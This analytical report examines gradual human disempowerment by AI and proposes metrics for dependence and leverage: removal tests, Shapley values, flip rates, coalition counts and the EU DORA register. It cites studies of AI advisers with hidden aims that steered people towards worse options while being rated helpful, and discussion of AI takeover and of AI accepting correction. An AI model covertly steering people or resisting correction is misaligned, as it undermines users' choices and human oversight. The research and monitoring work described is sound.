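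The most direct criticism, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI invest for them, ask truthful AI advisers what was about to go wrong, and tax any income that AI systems earned. Unless the AI is misaligned, the few people who run the leading companies and governments would have little reason to let themselves lose control. On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among humans. The post guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

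Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this, arguing that property is worth something only if a state enforces the owner's claim, so relying on capital makes people depend more on the state. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners can lose their position, but the aristocrats lost theirs to other people. Both sides expect people who live on wages to lose leverage, so for them the dispute is mostly about who gains it.

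Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out conflict. It describes changes that reinforce each other but hardly any that counteract them, as if no one would organise to oppose a slide towards disaster. People have often resisted, redirected or regulated technologies, and how they interpret AI may matter as much as what it does. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competition to defeat it and AI-assisted policing to make protest less effective. Neither side estimates how strong these forces are. In Mohseni's terms, strikes, boycotts and bans are costs that people can impose, so a backlash would be most effective while AI companies and governments still needed the people protesting.

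### Would people be safe without leverage?

Some writers doubt that people will ever stop being useful. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues that well-paid jobs may survive even if AI is better at every task, because the supply of AI is limited. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 tax returns or 10 client interviews, while an accountant can do one of either in an hour. In the time the AI takes to conduct an interview, it could have prepared 10 returns, while the accountant could have prepared only one. It therefore makes sense to leave the interviews to the accountant, even though the AI is ten times faster at them.

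An hour of the accountant's work saves a tenth of an hour of computing, so the accountant can earn at most 50 euros an hour when an hour of computing is worth 500 euros, and at most 5 if that value falls to 50. Comparative advantage means that people contribute something, but Mohseni points out that their contribution must also be worth more than the share they need. Smith acknowledges an exception, that starving people to make more AI might be profitable if energy can be turned into computing.

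Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggests instead that people may still be needed because people care about other people. A client might always prefer a human accountant, for example. This could preserve many jobs, but only if clients have money, and the accountant would be needed by other people rather than by the AI.

Very unequal partnerships can last in nature. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, have survived even though their hosts took over most of their genes. But one single-celled organism lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential part of the mitochondrion's work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States collapsed after tractors and cars replaced them. People set the conditions under which the animals they still breed survive.

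Law could protect people who have nothing left to trade, just as pensioners can collect their pensions without having to be useful. The economist Robin Hanson argues that what matters is a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on what they own. AI systems might need the same courts to enforce agreements among themselves, so they could put their own property at risk by attacking human property. In the worked case, a fully independent AI would leave people their quarter if it would lose more than a quarter of its output by breaking the legal order.

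The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that the systems gain more from trade than from conflict. Their proposal excludes the most capable systems, which may need nothing from people. Mohseni adds that somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's alignment. Legal protection is therefore most credible while AI systems also need the law, and nobody knows how long that would be.

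Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who want only food, homes and entertainment might be very cheap to satisfy in a much larger economy. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, they are no worse off when bargaining fails. This is a gap in the more pessimistic view, since the model predicts harm only if the AI also wants the land, energy or materials that people use.

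People may want more than to be left in comfort, however. If they also value being able to correct the AI, Mohseni shows that an AI with nearly all the bargaining power must have an alignment of at least

$$\frac{\rho\,\bar g}{\rho\,\bar g+c}$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that people use their control to correct it, $\bar g$ is how much it values its goal at the agreed division, and $c$ is the weight people put on control. With $\bar g$ at 0.8 and $c$ at 0.2, the requirement is 0.67 if people correct the AI half the time and 0.8 if they always do. This requirement doesn't grow with capability, so it is much easier to meet than near-perfect alignment. But it does rise with the quality of oversight, because an AI has more to lose by submitting to people who will actually correct it.

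## Which metrics could track dependence and leverage?

The dispute over who will keep leverage as AI improves is partly about quantities that nobody tracks, such as how long it would take to replace an operator or how often people decide against an AI's advice. Competition authorities do track a related quantity, the concentration of markets. Their usual measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the sellers' market shares in per cent:

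$$HHI=\sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly scores $100^2$, or 10,000, on the index, and ten sellers of equal size score $10\times10^2$, or 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The index measures how few sellers a typical buyer can choose from, and anyone with sales figures can calculate it.

Suppose ten operators, including those of A and B, have equal shares of the market for accountants' AI agents. The example firm has no choice of agent for its client queries, because only A holds the client history, yet the market's score of 1,000 suggests that customers have plenty of choice. If all ten operators rent their machines from C, the score for their machine suppliers is 10,000. The index can also rise when dependence doesn't. If A's operator improved its agent and won half the market, the score for agents would climb to about 2,800, even if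 every new customer could return to its old operator within a day.

A buyer can apply the same formula to its own spending. If the firm pays 90 per cent of its AI budget to A's operator and 10 per cent to B's, its score is $90^2+10^2$, or 8,200. This score is closer to the firm's real position, but it still omits C because the firm pays C nothing.

### Removing one party at a time

A removal test starts from the firm's plans instead of its payments. If $v(S)$ is the number of goals the firm can reach with the help of the parties in $S$, and $N$ is the set of all parties, the score of party $j$ is

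$$R_j=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})$$

For the example firm, the test gives these results:

| Party removed | Staff schedule | Tax returns | Client queries | Goals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Reachable | Reachable through A | Reachable | 0 |
| A | Reachable | Reachable through B | Lost | 1 |
| C | Reachable | Lost | Lost | 2 |
| A and B together | Reachable | Lost | Lost | 2 |

C has the highest score of any single party, although the firm has no contract with it. The test requires only a list of plans and suppliers, whereas the recursive power equation and the formula for negotiation potential also require data on who else each party could deal with.

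B's score of zero is misleading, because a manager who cancelled B's contract on that basis would raise A's score from 1 to 2. Testing pairs of parties reveals the problem, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of parties grows. Three parties have 7 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. An analyst with 30 suppliers could test the 435 pairs and then any larger groups that share an owner, a location or a government.

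The test also assumes that everyone else carries on as before. If A's operator went bankrupt, its thousand customers would all look for a replacement in the same week, and B's operator might not have the capacity to take them. The score weights all goals equally, and it treats an hour's outage the same as a permanent loss.

### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation among those who produce them. If the parties arrive one at a time, the party whose arrival makes a goal reachable gets the credit for it. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival. In the firm, B gets some credit for being a spare.

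With three parties there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Who makes tax returns possible | Who makes client queries possible |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | C |
| A, C, B | C | C |
| B, A, C | C | C |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | A |

C gets the credit four times for tax returns and three times for client queries, so its value is $7/6$. A gets it once for tax returns and three times for client queries, which gives $4/6$, or $2/3$. B gets it once, for a value of $1/6$. The values add up to 2, the number of goals that need AI. For larger networks, a general formula gives the same result without listing every order:

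$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parties, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parties in $S$ arrive before $j$.

A market share averages over all customers, while the Shapley value describes one customer's plans, so the two can differ greatly. The operators of A and B each have a tenth of their market, but A's Shapley value is four times B's. C might have only 30 per cent of the cloud market, which would look fairly harmless, but it has 58 per cent of the total Shapley value in this network.

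Shapley values are awkward to track over time for two reasons. First, they depend on how much of the network the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a chip maker that both operators need as much as they need C, C's value falls from $7/6$ to $3/4$, although C can still stop both goals by itself. Second, C's value can rise when the firm becomes safer. If, in the original network, the firm gives B a usable copy of the client history, C's value rises to $4/3$, because the values must still add up to 2 and A is no longer irreplaceable. That rise makes some sense as a prediction about money, since a cloud company can keep more of the gains when the operators above it compete. But it is wrong as a measure of the firm's exposure to C, because C could already stop both goals. C's removal score is 2 in all three cases.

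### How long it takes to replace a supplier

Neither method shows how long a loss would last. For that, the firm needs to estimate how many months it would take to restore each goal after losing a supplier and how much each month would cost. If $T_{jg}$ is the time needed to restore goal $g$ after losing party $j$, $\ell_g$ is the monthly loss while the goal is out of reach, $n_j$ is the notice the firm gets and $K_j$ is the one-off cost of changing, the total loss is

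$$L_j=K_j+\sum_g \ell_g\cdot\max(T_{jg}-n_j,\,0)$$

The answers to client queries are worth 40,000 euros a year to the firm. If A's operator charges 4,000, the firm gains 36,000 a year, or 3,000 a month. Suppose B would need four months and 6,000 euros to build a new client history. If A disappeared without notice, the firm would lose

$$6{,}000+4\times3{,}000=18{,}000$$

euros. B would take over the tax returns at once, so they add nothing. If C closed, suppose both operators could move to another cloud within a month at their own expense. During the tax season, when a month without tax returns costs the firm 10,000 euros, it would lose 13,000 in total. At other times it would lose only 3,000. C stops more goals than A, but losing A costs the firm more because its history is harder to replace than C's machines.

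By the same formula, three months' warning would halve the loss from A's departure to 9,000 euros, because the firm could start rebuilding the history while A still worked. Fable 5's customers had almost no warning of its withdrawal. A long notice period in a contract weakens an operator's threat to leave, though it doesn't bind a government.

Most firms would have to guess $T_{jg}$, and their guesses would measure how dependent they believe they are. A manager who thinks B could answer client queries tomorrow would enter zero and conclude that A had no leverage. She could check by moving a few clients to B and timing how long it takes to match A's quality. This test would still understate the delay if hundreds of firms had to switch at once.

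### Performance after a planned withdrawal

Replacement by the firm's own staff needs a different test. The firm would switch off an agent for a planned period and compare three levels of performance: before the firm adopted the agent, while using it, and after losing it. They give two ratios:

$$r_{\text{loss}}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{with}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{skill}}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

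The loss ratio shows how much of its current output the firm could keep without the agent. The skill ratio shows whether people have become worse at working alone. Suppose an employee handled 20 queries a day before A arrived, handles 60 with A, and returns to 20 when A is switched off. The loss ratio is 0.33 and the skill ratio is 1. If a better version of A raised the employee's output to 100 queries a day, the loss ratio would fall to 0.20 even though the employee could still handle 20 alone. Someone who tracked only the loss ratio would wrongly conclude that the employee's skills had declined.

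The Polish colonoscopy study is one of the few that measured all three levels. The doctors' detection rates give a loss ratio of 0.89 and a skill ratio of 0.79, though busier clinics may account for part of the fall in detection.

Most comparisons lack one of the levels. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial by researchers at Anthropic in which 55 per cent of the statistical analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If performance is the share of analyses free of serious flaws, performance without AI was 48 per cent of performance with it. That figure measures how much the agent helped. It is not a loss ratio and cannot show whether analysts' skills had declined, because nobody in the trial had relied on the agent for months and then lost it.

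Repeated tests are better than a single one, particularly if lost skills are hard to recover. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how people's capability and their delegation to AI affect each other. They assume that learning requires both existing capability and practice, and that people forget what they don't use. Their model has a critical threshold for catastrophic loss of capability. If real workplaces have such thresholds, a skill ratio that drops from 0.95 to 0.90 to 0.80 over three tests is a warning, even if the latest value is still acceptable.

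A firm can easily make its own results look good by announcing the test in advance or choosing a quiet week. Random dates would help, and staff could work on copies of past cases so that no client has to wait. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND study, recommends that organisations assess more broadly whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping expertise, institutional knowledge and the bodies in which people deliberate. A team might pass a test of individual skill even though nobody remembers who used to approve difficult cases.

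### The balance between two parties

The measures so far describe one side's losses, but in Emerson's theory a power advantage is the difference between how much each party depends on the other. An analyst can estimate it by comparing what each party would lose if the relation ended and both turned to their best alternatives.

If the example firm makes a profit of 120,000 euros a year, losing the 36,000 it gains from A's answers would cut that profit by 30 per cent. A's operator would lose the firm's 4,000-euro fee but save the 2,000 it spends on serving the firm, a net loss of 2,000. If the operator has a thousand such customers, it makes a profit of 2 million euros a year, so losing the firm would cut its profit by 0.1 per cent. The firm's loss would be 18 times the operator's in euros and 300 times the operator's as a share of profit.

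Both comparisons are legitimate. The amounts in euros show how the two sides share the gains from their deal, while the shares of profit are a better guide to which side could survive longer without a deal. An analyst who switches between them from one year to the next could report a change in leverage that never happened.

The difference alone also hides how much each side could lose. If each would lose 60 per cent of its profit, the difference is zero, just as it is when neither would lose anything. It is therefore better to report both losses than only the difference. The difference can also change without anything changing inside the relation. If half of the operator's customers agreed to leave together unless it changed its terms, the operator would have to weigh keeping those terms against losing half its profit, though each customer's own dependence would be the same as before.

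### A measure from international trade

Economists have studied a similar problem between states for much longer. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains power over its trading partners when they would find it hard to do without the trade. Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger developed this idea in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), where a powerful country influences others by threatening to cut off trade or finance. Its power depends on how much of their supply it controls and how easily they could replace that supply.

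A standard model of a buyer who mixes several suppliers combines the two. Let $\beta$ be the share of the buyer's costs that goes on a type of input, such as AI agents, and $\omega$ the part of that spending that goes to one supplier. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes how readily the buyer can swap suppliers. At $\sigma=5$, a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's relative price leads the buyer to cut its relative purchases from that supplier by about 5 per cent. If the supplier disappears, the buyer's cost of producing the same output is multiplied by

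$$(1-\omega)^{-\beta/(\sigma-1)}$$

provided $\sigma$ is greater than 1. If AI agents make up 10 per cent of a buyer's costs, the formula gives these increases:

| Supplier's share of AI spending | Cost increase if substitution is hard ($\sigma=2$) | Cost increase if substitution is easy ($\sigma=5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 17.5% | 4.1% |
| 95% | 34.9% | 7.8% |
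| 100% | No limit | No limit |

A supplier that receives half the spending of a buyer that can't easily switch has nearly as much power as one that receives 95 per cent of the spending of a buyer that can. The loss rises steeply near the bottom of the table. Reducing the supplier's share from 95 per cent to 80 per cent halves the increase in the left-hand column, so a buyer can protect itself considerably by sending a small part of its work elsewhere. Similarly, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger think countries could become much more secure by diversifying the few sectors that a dominant power controls almost entirely.

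When applied to AI, the formula understates the power of operators whose services cost little but matter a lot. The example firm pays 4,000 euros for answers to client queries and would lose nine times that amount a year without them. A person who uses a free chatbot spends nothing, so the formula assigns the operator no power. It also leaves out C unless the analyst includes the operators' own spending. C receives everything they spend on computing, so in the model they would stop operating if C left, although they could move to another cloud within a month.

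The elasticity is hard to estimate too. Researchers can observe how customers respond to a 5 per cent price rise, but this may reveal little about what they would do if the service vanished, because the customers who respond first are those who can leave most easily. Substitution is usually harder in the first week than after a year, so a single value of $\sigma$ cannot describe both periods.

### Who can settle a decision

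Prices and lost output are poor measures for a parliament or a company board, where the question is whether people still make the decisions. Moon and Boudreaux study this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They begin with decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

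Three proposed measures are the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can settle which choices; the size of the minimal coalitions; and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems.

Suppose the example firm has three partners who decide by majority vote. Any two of them can settle a question, so there are three minimal coalitions, each with two people. Together with the group of all three, this makes four decisive coalitions. If an AI replaces one partner, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same, but two of the three minimal ones now include the AI. Here are some other changes to the vote:

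| Voters | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Size of each minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions that include an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 4 | 3 | 2 | None |
| Two people and one AI | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| One person and two AIs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Three people and two AIs | 16 | 10 | 3 | 9 of 10 |
| One AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce people's influence, two of which appear in the table. In "disenfranchisement", people drop out of the decision, as in the last row. In "AI enfranchisement", AI systems join the group that decides. When two AIs join the three partners, the minimal coalitions grow from two members to three. Only one of the ten new minimal coalitions consists entirely of people, yet an analyst who took larger coalitions as a sign of broader participation would report an improvement.

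The composition of minimal winning coalitions can also mislead. If two people and one AI decide by majority vote, any two of them can win, so each voter belongs to two of the three minimal coalitions. The Shapley value, which for a vote is the share of possible voting orders in which a voter tips the result, is one-third for each of them. The two-thirds figure for the AI is useful for tracking how often people could decide without an AI, but it is a poor guide to how much one AI controls.

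The row with two AIs also depends on whether they are separate parties. If they are copies of one model with the same instructions, and always vote alike, they win every vote. Counted as one party, they are the only minimal coalition. An analyst who counted them separately would still find the person in two of the three minimal coalitions.

### The end state

In the formal end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The firm would reach this state if the partners handed every decision to one AI. They might start with appointments, then gradually add fees and which clients to accept. Each step would change the distribution of decisive coalitions, because the AI alone would be decisive for one more kind of choice.

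In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave this state. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be expensive and complicated. The formal condition makes leaving harder if "all choices" includes the choice of who decides, because the partners could then no longer vote to take their powers back.

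But a firm can meet this condition without AI being in control. Three partners who decide everything unanimously form a single minimal coalition for all choices, as does a founder who decides everything alone, and both are ordinary ways to run a small firm. An analyst looking for a loss of human control would have to check who is in the last coalition as well as how many coalitions remain. The firm's owners might also keep some power outside the vote, such as the power to cancel the AI's contract.

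*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it, and gives each quantity its own symbol but no procedure for measuring it. A firm's partners might let an AI make every routine decision but be able to take over again in a day, so their current influence would be low but easy to restore. Partners at another firm might still cast every vote but could soon lose influence because the last person who understands the accounts is about to retire. Coalition counts measure only current influence, so replacement times and withdrawal tests are needed to assess whether people can keep or regain it.

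### A person who votes on an AI's information

Suppose the manager alone decides which accounting software the firm buys, but everything she knows about the products comes from A. There is one minimal coalition, and its only member is a person. All three measures would be the same if she had spent a month testing the software herself. A formal count of votes therefore doesn't show her dependence on A for information.

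Moon and Boudreaux anticipate part of this problem with their remaining mechanism, "agenda control", in which an AI affects which options reach decision-makers. If four products would suit the firm and A mentions only two, the manager can choose either of those by herself, but she needs A to tell her about the others. An analyst who considered all four would therefore put A in the minimal coalition for the two it omitted. But the analyst has to know what A omitted, and Boudreaux warns that the decision-makers wouldn't know about the excluded options. A search by a colleague or another operator's agent would reveal at least some of them.

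An AI can also influence a choice when every option is visible. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this in the Anthropic trial of statistical analyses. Fifty professional analysts worked with an AI coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end it. During the evaluation, they made four open-ended choices, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this, and the agent made the best honest case for the option it was assigned.

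On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent 86 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. The trial's main measure is the difference that the agent's preference makes:

$$F=P(\text{analyst chooses X}\mid\text{agent favours X})-P(\text{analyst chooses X}\mid\text{agent favours Y})$$

This "flip rate" is zero if the agent's preference has no effect on the choice and 100 percentage points if it always determines the choice. For the analytical choices, it was 72 points. Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

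The agent's preference on the final recommendation shifted the result by only 17 points, which could have been chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so another trial is needed to confirm the link. It suggests that an audit should examine the steps before a vote, because an adviser can have most of its influence there.

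These results can be combined with the partners' majority vote. Suppose three partners choose between two defensible options, and each separately follows A's preference 86 per cent of the time. At least two of them will then do so with probability

$$0.86^3+3\times0.86^2\times0.14\approx0.95$$

If A instead had one of the three votes and gave no advice, and the two human partners were equally likely to vote either way, A's side would win 75 per cent of the time. In this example, an adviser without a vote has more influence than a voter without a voice. The coalition measures rank the two arrangements the other way round. (The calculation applies only to close questions, since partners would presumably reject advice they could see was bad.)

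Asking people how much they relied on the agent would not have revealed this influence. More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that self-reports show only part of an AI's influence.

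User satisfaction is also a poor warning sign. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87 per cent of participants called one of these advisers helpful and 79 per cent the other, compared with 98 per cent for the neutral adviser.

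### Independence and deference

Formal work on multi-agent systems offers a way to include information in the coalition measures. In *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021) study agents that act on what others communicate to them. The paper defines an independent component as a coalition whose members receive no input from anyone outside it. In its example, two trains approach a tunnel with room for one, tell each other how urgent their journeys are, and let the more urgent train go first. The two trains together are an independent component, but neither is one alone because each receives input from the other.

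The manager who decides using A's information is decisive but not independent. The smallest coalition that is both would include A and any sources A uses. This test counts A as part of the decision again, but applied strictly it also counts almost everyone else, because a manager who reads a newspaper depends on its reporters, who depend on their own sources.

A more useful measure is how much a decision would change if the information changed. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates this for three simulated agents that push a box past obstacles. It measures how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly, then adds up these sensitivities to find which agents depend most on which others. The leading agent often changed with the phase of the task, such as pushing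 straight or turning the box. The flip rate is a rough equivalent for people, since measuring it also involves changing one party's position and observing the other's response. If influence among people and AI varies in the same way, a manager could follow A closely on software and hardly at all on hiring, and one overall rate would hide the difference.

A simpler candidate is how often people override an AI's recommendations. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking this over time, along with how long people have to decide and how many tasks an AI has authority over. Organisations could easily calculate an override rate, but it depends on both how accurate the AI is and how carefully people check it. Suppose A gets 5 returns in 100 wrong and an accountant corrects all of them. If A's errors drop to 1 in 100, her override rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, although she still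 catches every error. The rate would also fall, to zero, if she stopped checking.

The firm can separate the two by planting known errors. If it slips 20 wrong returns into a month's work, the accountant should catch about as many after A improves as before. A fall from 19 to 8 would show that her oversight had weakened, however A had changed. The firm would have to remove the planted errors before any client saw them. The test works only for tasks with right answers, so for judgement calls like those of the 50 analysts, the firm would need flip rates.

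A high flip rate isn't necessarily bad either. The analysts who used the agent made far fewer serious errors, so they had good reason to take its advice seriously. Sharma and colleagues likewise regard deference as neither disempowering nor harmful in itself. The flip rate measures how much power someone would gain by choosing the agent's preferences, not whether anyone has used that power. In the trial, the preferences were random and both options were defensible, but an operator that could set the preferences for thousands of firms would have much more to gain.

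### A proposed set of indicators

The six indicators below are a proposal. Nobody has tested them as a set, and no research supports particular cut-off values, so the signals are changes over time rather than levels. The middle column applies them to the example firm, using the figures invented for it above.

| Indicator | Example firm now | Reading that would signal rising leverage |
|---|---|---|
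| Goals lost when a party or pair of parties disappears | C: 2, A: 1, B: 0; A and B together: 2 | A party's count rises, for example because a backup turns out to share its supplier |
| Months needed to replace a party, minus notice | 4 months for A's work on client queries | The gap grows, or the contract shortens the notice |
| Performance after a planned withdrawal, relative to performance before AI | Not tested | The ratio falls from one test to the next |
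| Each side's loss if the relation ends | 30% of the firm's profit, 0.1% of the operator's | The firm's loss rises while the operator's stays the same or falls |
| Flip rate on judgement calls, and share of planted errors caught | Not tested | The flip rate rises, particularly if people also catch fewer errors |
| Share of minimal coalitions that consist only of people | 100% while the three partners vote | The share falls, particularly for decisions about the AI's own role |

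The first four metrics mostly concern operators and suppliers. The flip rate indicates how much influence is available to whoever sets an agent's preferences. That would normally be the operator, but it could be the AI system itself if it had goals of its own. The set leaves out market concentration because that measure describes markets rather than customers, and Shapley values because they can change even when a party's power to stop a goal stays the same. The trade formula would suit a national statistical office, which could estimate spending shares for whole industries but couldn't run a removal test on every firm.

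Averaging the six metrics into one score would be a mistake, because the fact that a firm's partners still cast every vote could hide its inability to replace its client history. It would be better to look at the metrics in combination. If the firm's loss from a break rises because A has become more useful, but the replacement gap stays at zero, the loss figure is probably wrong, since a firm that can switch at once should lose little. If both rise, A's operator could demand more.

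The indicators can also show which precautions work. If the firm obtained a usable copy of its client history and B could read it, A's count would fall from 1 to 0 and the replacement gap would fall from four months to perhaps a few days. C's count would stay at 2 until one of the operators moved to another cloud.

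## What data exist for mapping dependence on AI, and what do they miss?

The example firm could work out most of the six indicators from its own records and a few tests. Measuring them across a whole economy would require comparable data from thousands of firms. Finance comes closest to having such data, because the European Union has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers since January 2025. Outside finance, researchers have to combine surveys of use, incident records and operators' own reports.

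### The EU's register of technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law that makes financial firms prepare for failures of their technology. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024), each firm fills in linked tables about its contracts for technology services. The tables record each supplier and its parent company, the firm's yearly spending on each contract and each direct supplier, and the business functions that each service supports.

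For functions it considers critical or important, the firm also chooses one of four levels of reliance. The highest means that a disruption would severely interrupt the function immediately and for a long time. The firm then rates how easily it could replace the supplier, on a four-step scale from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable". If replacement would be very hard, the firm must state whether the reason is a lack of real alternatives (a sole source), the difficulty of moving its data and work (lock-in), or both. Other fields record whether the firm has an exit plan, whether it has identified an alternative supplier, and how hard it would be to do the work itself.

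The register also goes beyond direct suppliers. A supplier has rank 1 if it has a contract with the firm, rank 2 if it works for a rank 1 supplier, and so on. Accountancy firms don't have to keep such a register, although the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions advice to the Commission on whether to include audit firms. (The ESAs, or European Supervisory Authorities, are the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets.) If the rules did apply to the example firm, and it classed both tax returns and client queries as critical, its entries might look like this:

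| Field | A for tax returns | B for tax returns | A for client queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of reliance | Low | Low | Full |
| Difficulty of replacing the supplier | Easy | Easy | Highly complex |
| Reason for the difficulty | – | – | Moving the client history |
| Alternative supplier | B | A | B, after four months |
| Supplier at rank 2 | C | C | C |

Every rating for tax returns is correct, but together the ratings don't show the firm's exposure to C. Firms rate their direct suppliers (and, in corporate groups, the first supplier outside the group), so the manager would not have to rate how hard C is to replace. But C's identification code would appear under both operators, so a search for repeated codes would find it. A supervisor with every firm's register can run that search across a whole industry, which no single firm could do.

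If the manager decided that tax returns were not a critical function, she could leave C out of those entries. The Commission requires firms to list only subcontractors whose failure would impair a service that supports a critical function. Corporate groups also have to list the first supplier outside the group. The rule saves a lot of paperwork, but it lets a firm's own view of what is critical determine which links a supervisor can see.

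AI is also hard to identify in the data. Firms assign each service to one of 19 types, none of which is AI. An agent that runs on its operator's machines would probably count as online software, and a downloaded model as a software licence. Firms report what each contract costs, but this doesn't necessarily isolate spending on AI, since a single contract with Microsoft could cover both e-mail and AI. The data also have no entry for the model behind a service. When the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, a list of Anthropic's customers would not have shown which were using them.

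### The 19 critical suppliers

The ESAs first used the registers to choose which suppliers to supervise directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) lists the 19 they chose. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that they used four criteria. Under the act, these are how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Together, the criteria serve as a rough test of how removing a supplier would affect the entire industry.

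TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes the list of designated providers as a mix of big cloud companies, data centre operators, telecoms providers and financial technology specialists. První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it.

Their absence doesn't show that banks could manage without them. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, its contract is with Amazon. Anthropic is then a rank 2 supplier, and the bank has to list it only if Claude supports a critical function. The bank might start by using Claude to summarise meetings and two years later use it to screen loan applications. Anthropic would enter the register only when the bank reclassified the work, and by then leaving might already be expensive.

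Regulators seem to expect the list to grow. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, they signalled that direct supervision could eventually extend to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) links this to the industry's growing dependence on outside technology.

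Supervision has limits even for companies on the list. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. For instance, a European supervisor can inspect a supplier's outage plans but could not have overruled the American order in June.

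The 19 names are the main result the authorities have published from the registers. No totals seem to be public for the most useful fields, such as how many banks rate a supplier as impossible to replace or have no exit plan. The register is also slow. The authorities choose critical suppliers once a year, whereas Fable 5 went on sale, became unavailable and returned within about three weeks.

### What financial authorities measure

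The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has proposed indicators specifically for AI. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) groups them by what an authority would want to know:

| Question | Examples of the FSB's indicators |
|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside? | Share of AI applications that third parties provide; share that run off the firm's premises |
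| How critical is it? | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in banks' recovery plans |
| How concentrated is it? | Number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier or several closely connected ones |
| How easily could firms replace it? | Cost of switching and time needed; number of competing suppliers |
| How much of the financial system would a failure affect? | Share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations use outside AI |

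These cover much of what a dependence network needs, including suppliers' suppliers and the time needed to switch. But the table mostly lists data that authorities could collect. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most authorities collected data on AI use, but fewer than half did so every year and none more often. The FSB found little evidence that any of them had studied in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

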